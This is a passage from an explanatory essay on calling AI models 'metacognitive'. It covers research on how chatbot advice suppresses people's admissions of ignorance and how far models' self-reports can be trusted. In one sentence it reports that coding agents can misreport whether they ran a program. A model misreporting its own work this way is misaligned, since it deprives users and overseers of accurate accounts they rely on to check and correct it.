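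Having an AI's answer available can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the chatbot they used nearly always answered such questions incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

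In a later experiment without payment for accuracy, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the chatbot less and answer more accurately. But even with payment and a reminder before every question, people with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Showing the advice automatically had about the same effect as letting people ask for it.

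The results show that people will set aside their own doubts when given fluent but bad advice. They don't show that chatbots make people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose questions on which the advice was bad. When advice is usually right, answering more questions is sensible. None of the experiments compared confident advice with advice worded to express uncertainty, so they don't show whether that wording would help users keep their own doubts.

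### What the word leads people to expect

None of these studies tested how users react to the word "metacognition". But if some people read "85% confident" as "already verified", a product that claims to "monitor its own thinking" is likely to invite the same mistake. We expect people's self-monitoring to work across many situations. Someone who knows when they are unsure of a diagnosis will usually also know whether they have finished writing the report. The evidence does not justify expecting the same of models. Jev's rare reports of not knowing were almost always right, but it gave none on most of the questions that called for one. GPT-5's claims to know a fact were informative, but its denials were a poor guide to what it had retained.

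The word can also suggest that a model's account of itself can reliably replace inspecting it. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of asking models to report their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of analysing their internal workings. For now, there is reason not to rely on such reports, because coding agents can misreport even whether they ran a program, which is much easier to check than a reported belief.

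The case for keeping the word "metacognition" is that it draws attention to a useful ability that accuracy scores miss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that answers "I don't know" and refers the case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or patient information is missing. A buyer who compared products only on accuracy would overlook this ability. GPT-6 Sol beats Jev by 8 points on ordinary medical questions, but it would refer no more of the unanswerable ones to a doctor. The terms "monitoring" and "control" also help to locate faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's losses on programming jobs came from a badly set threshold for accepting work, which experience could correct, whereas a model with no information about its chances of success would have gained nothing by declining more jobs.

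These arguments apply to different readers. Researchers need a term that connects a model's uncertainty with what it does in response, and they can look up how a study measured both. Users see only the product, so a description of the particular ability and its limits is more useful to them. "Says when a question lacks information, but misses many cases" is less impressive than "metacognitive", but a doctor who reads it will know to keep checking. Similarly, a coding agent could list the tests it ran and the parts it did not test, so that readers are less likely to assume it checked everything.
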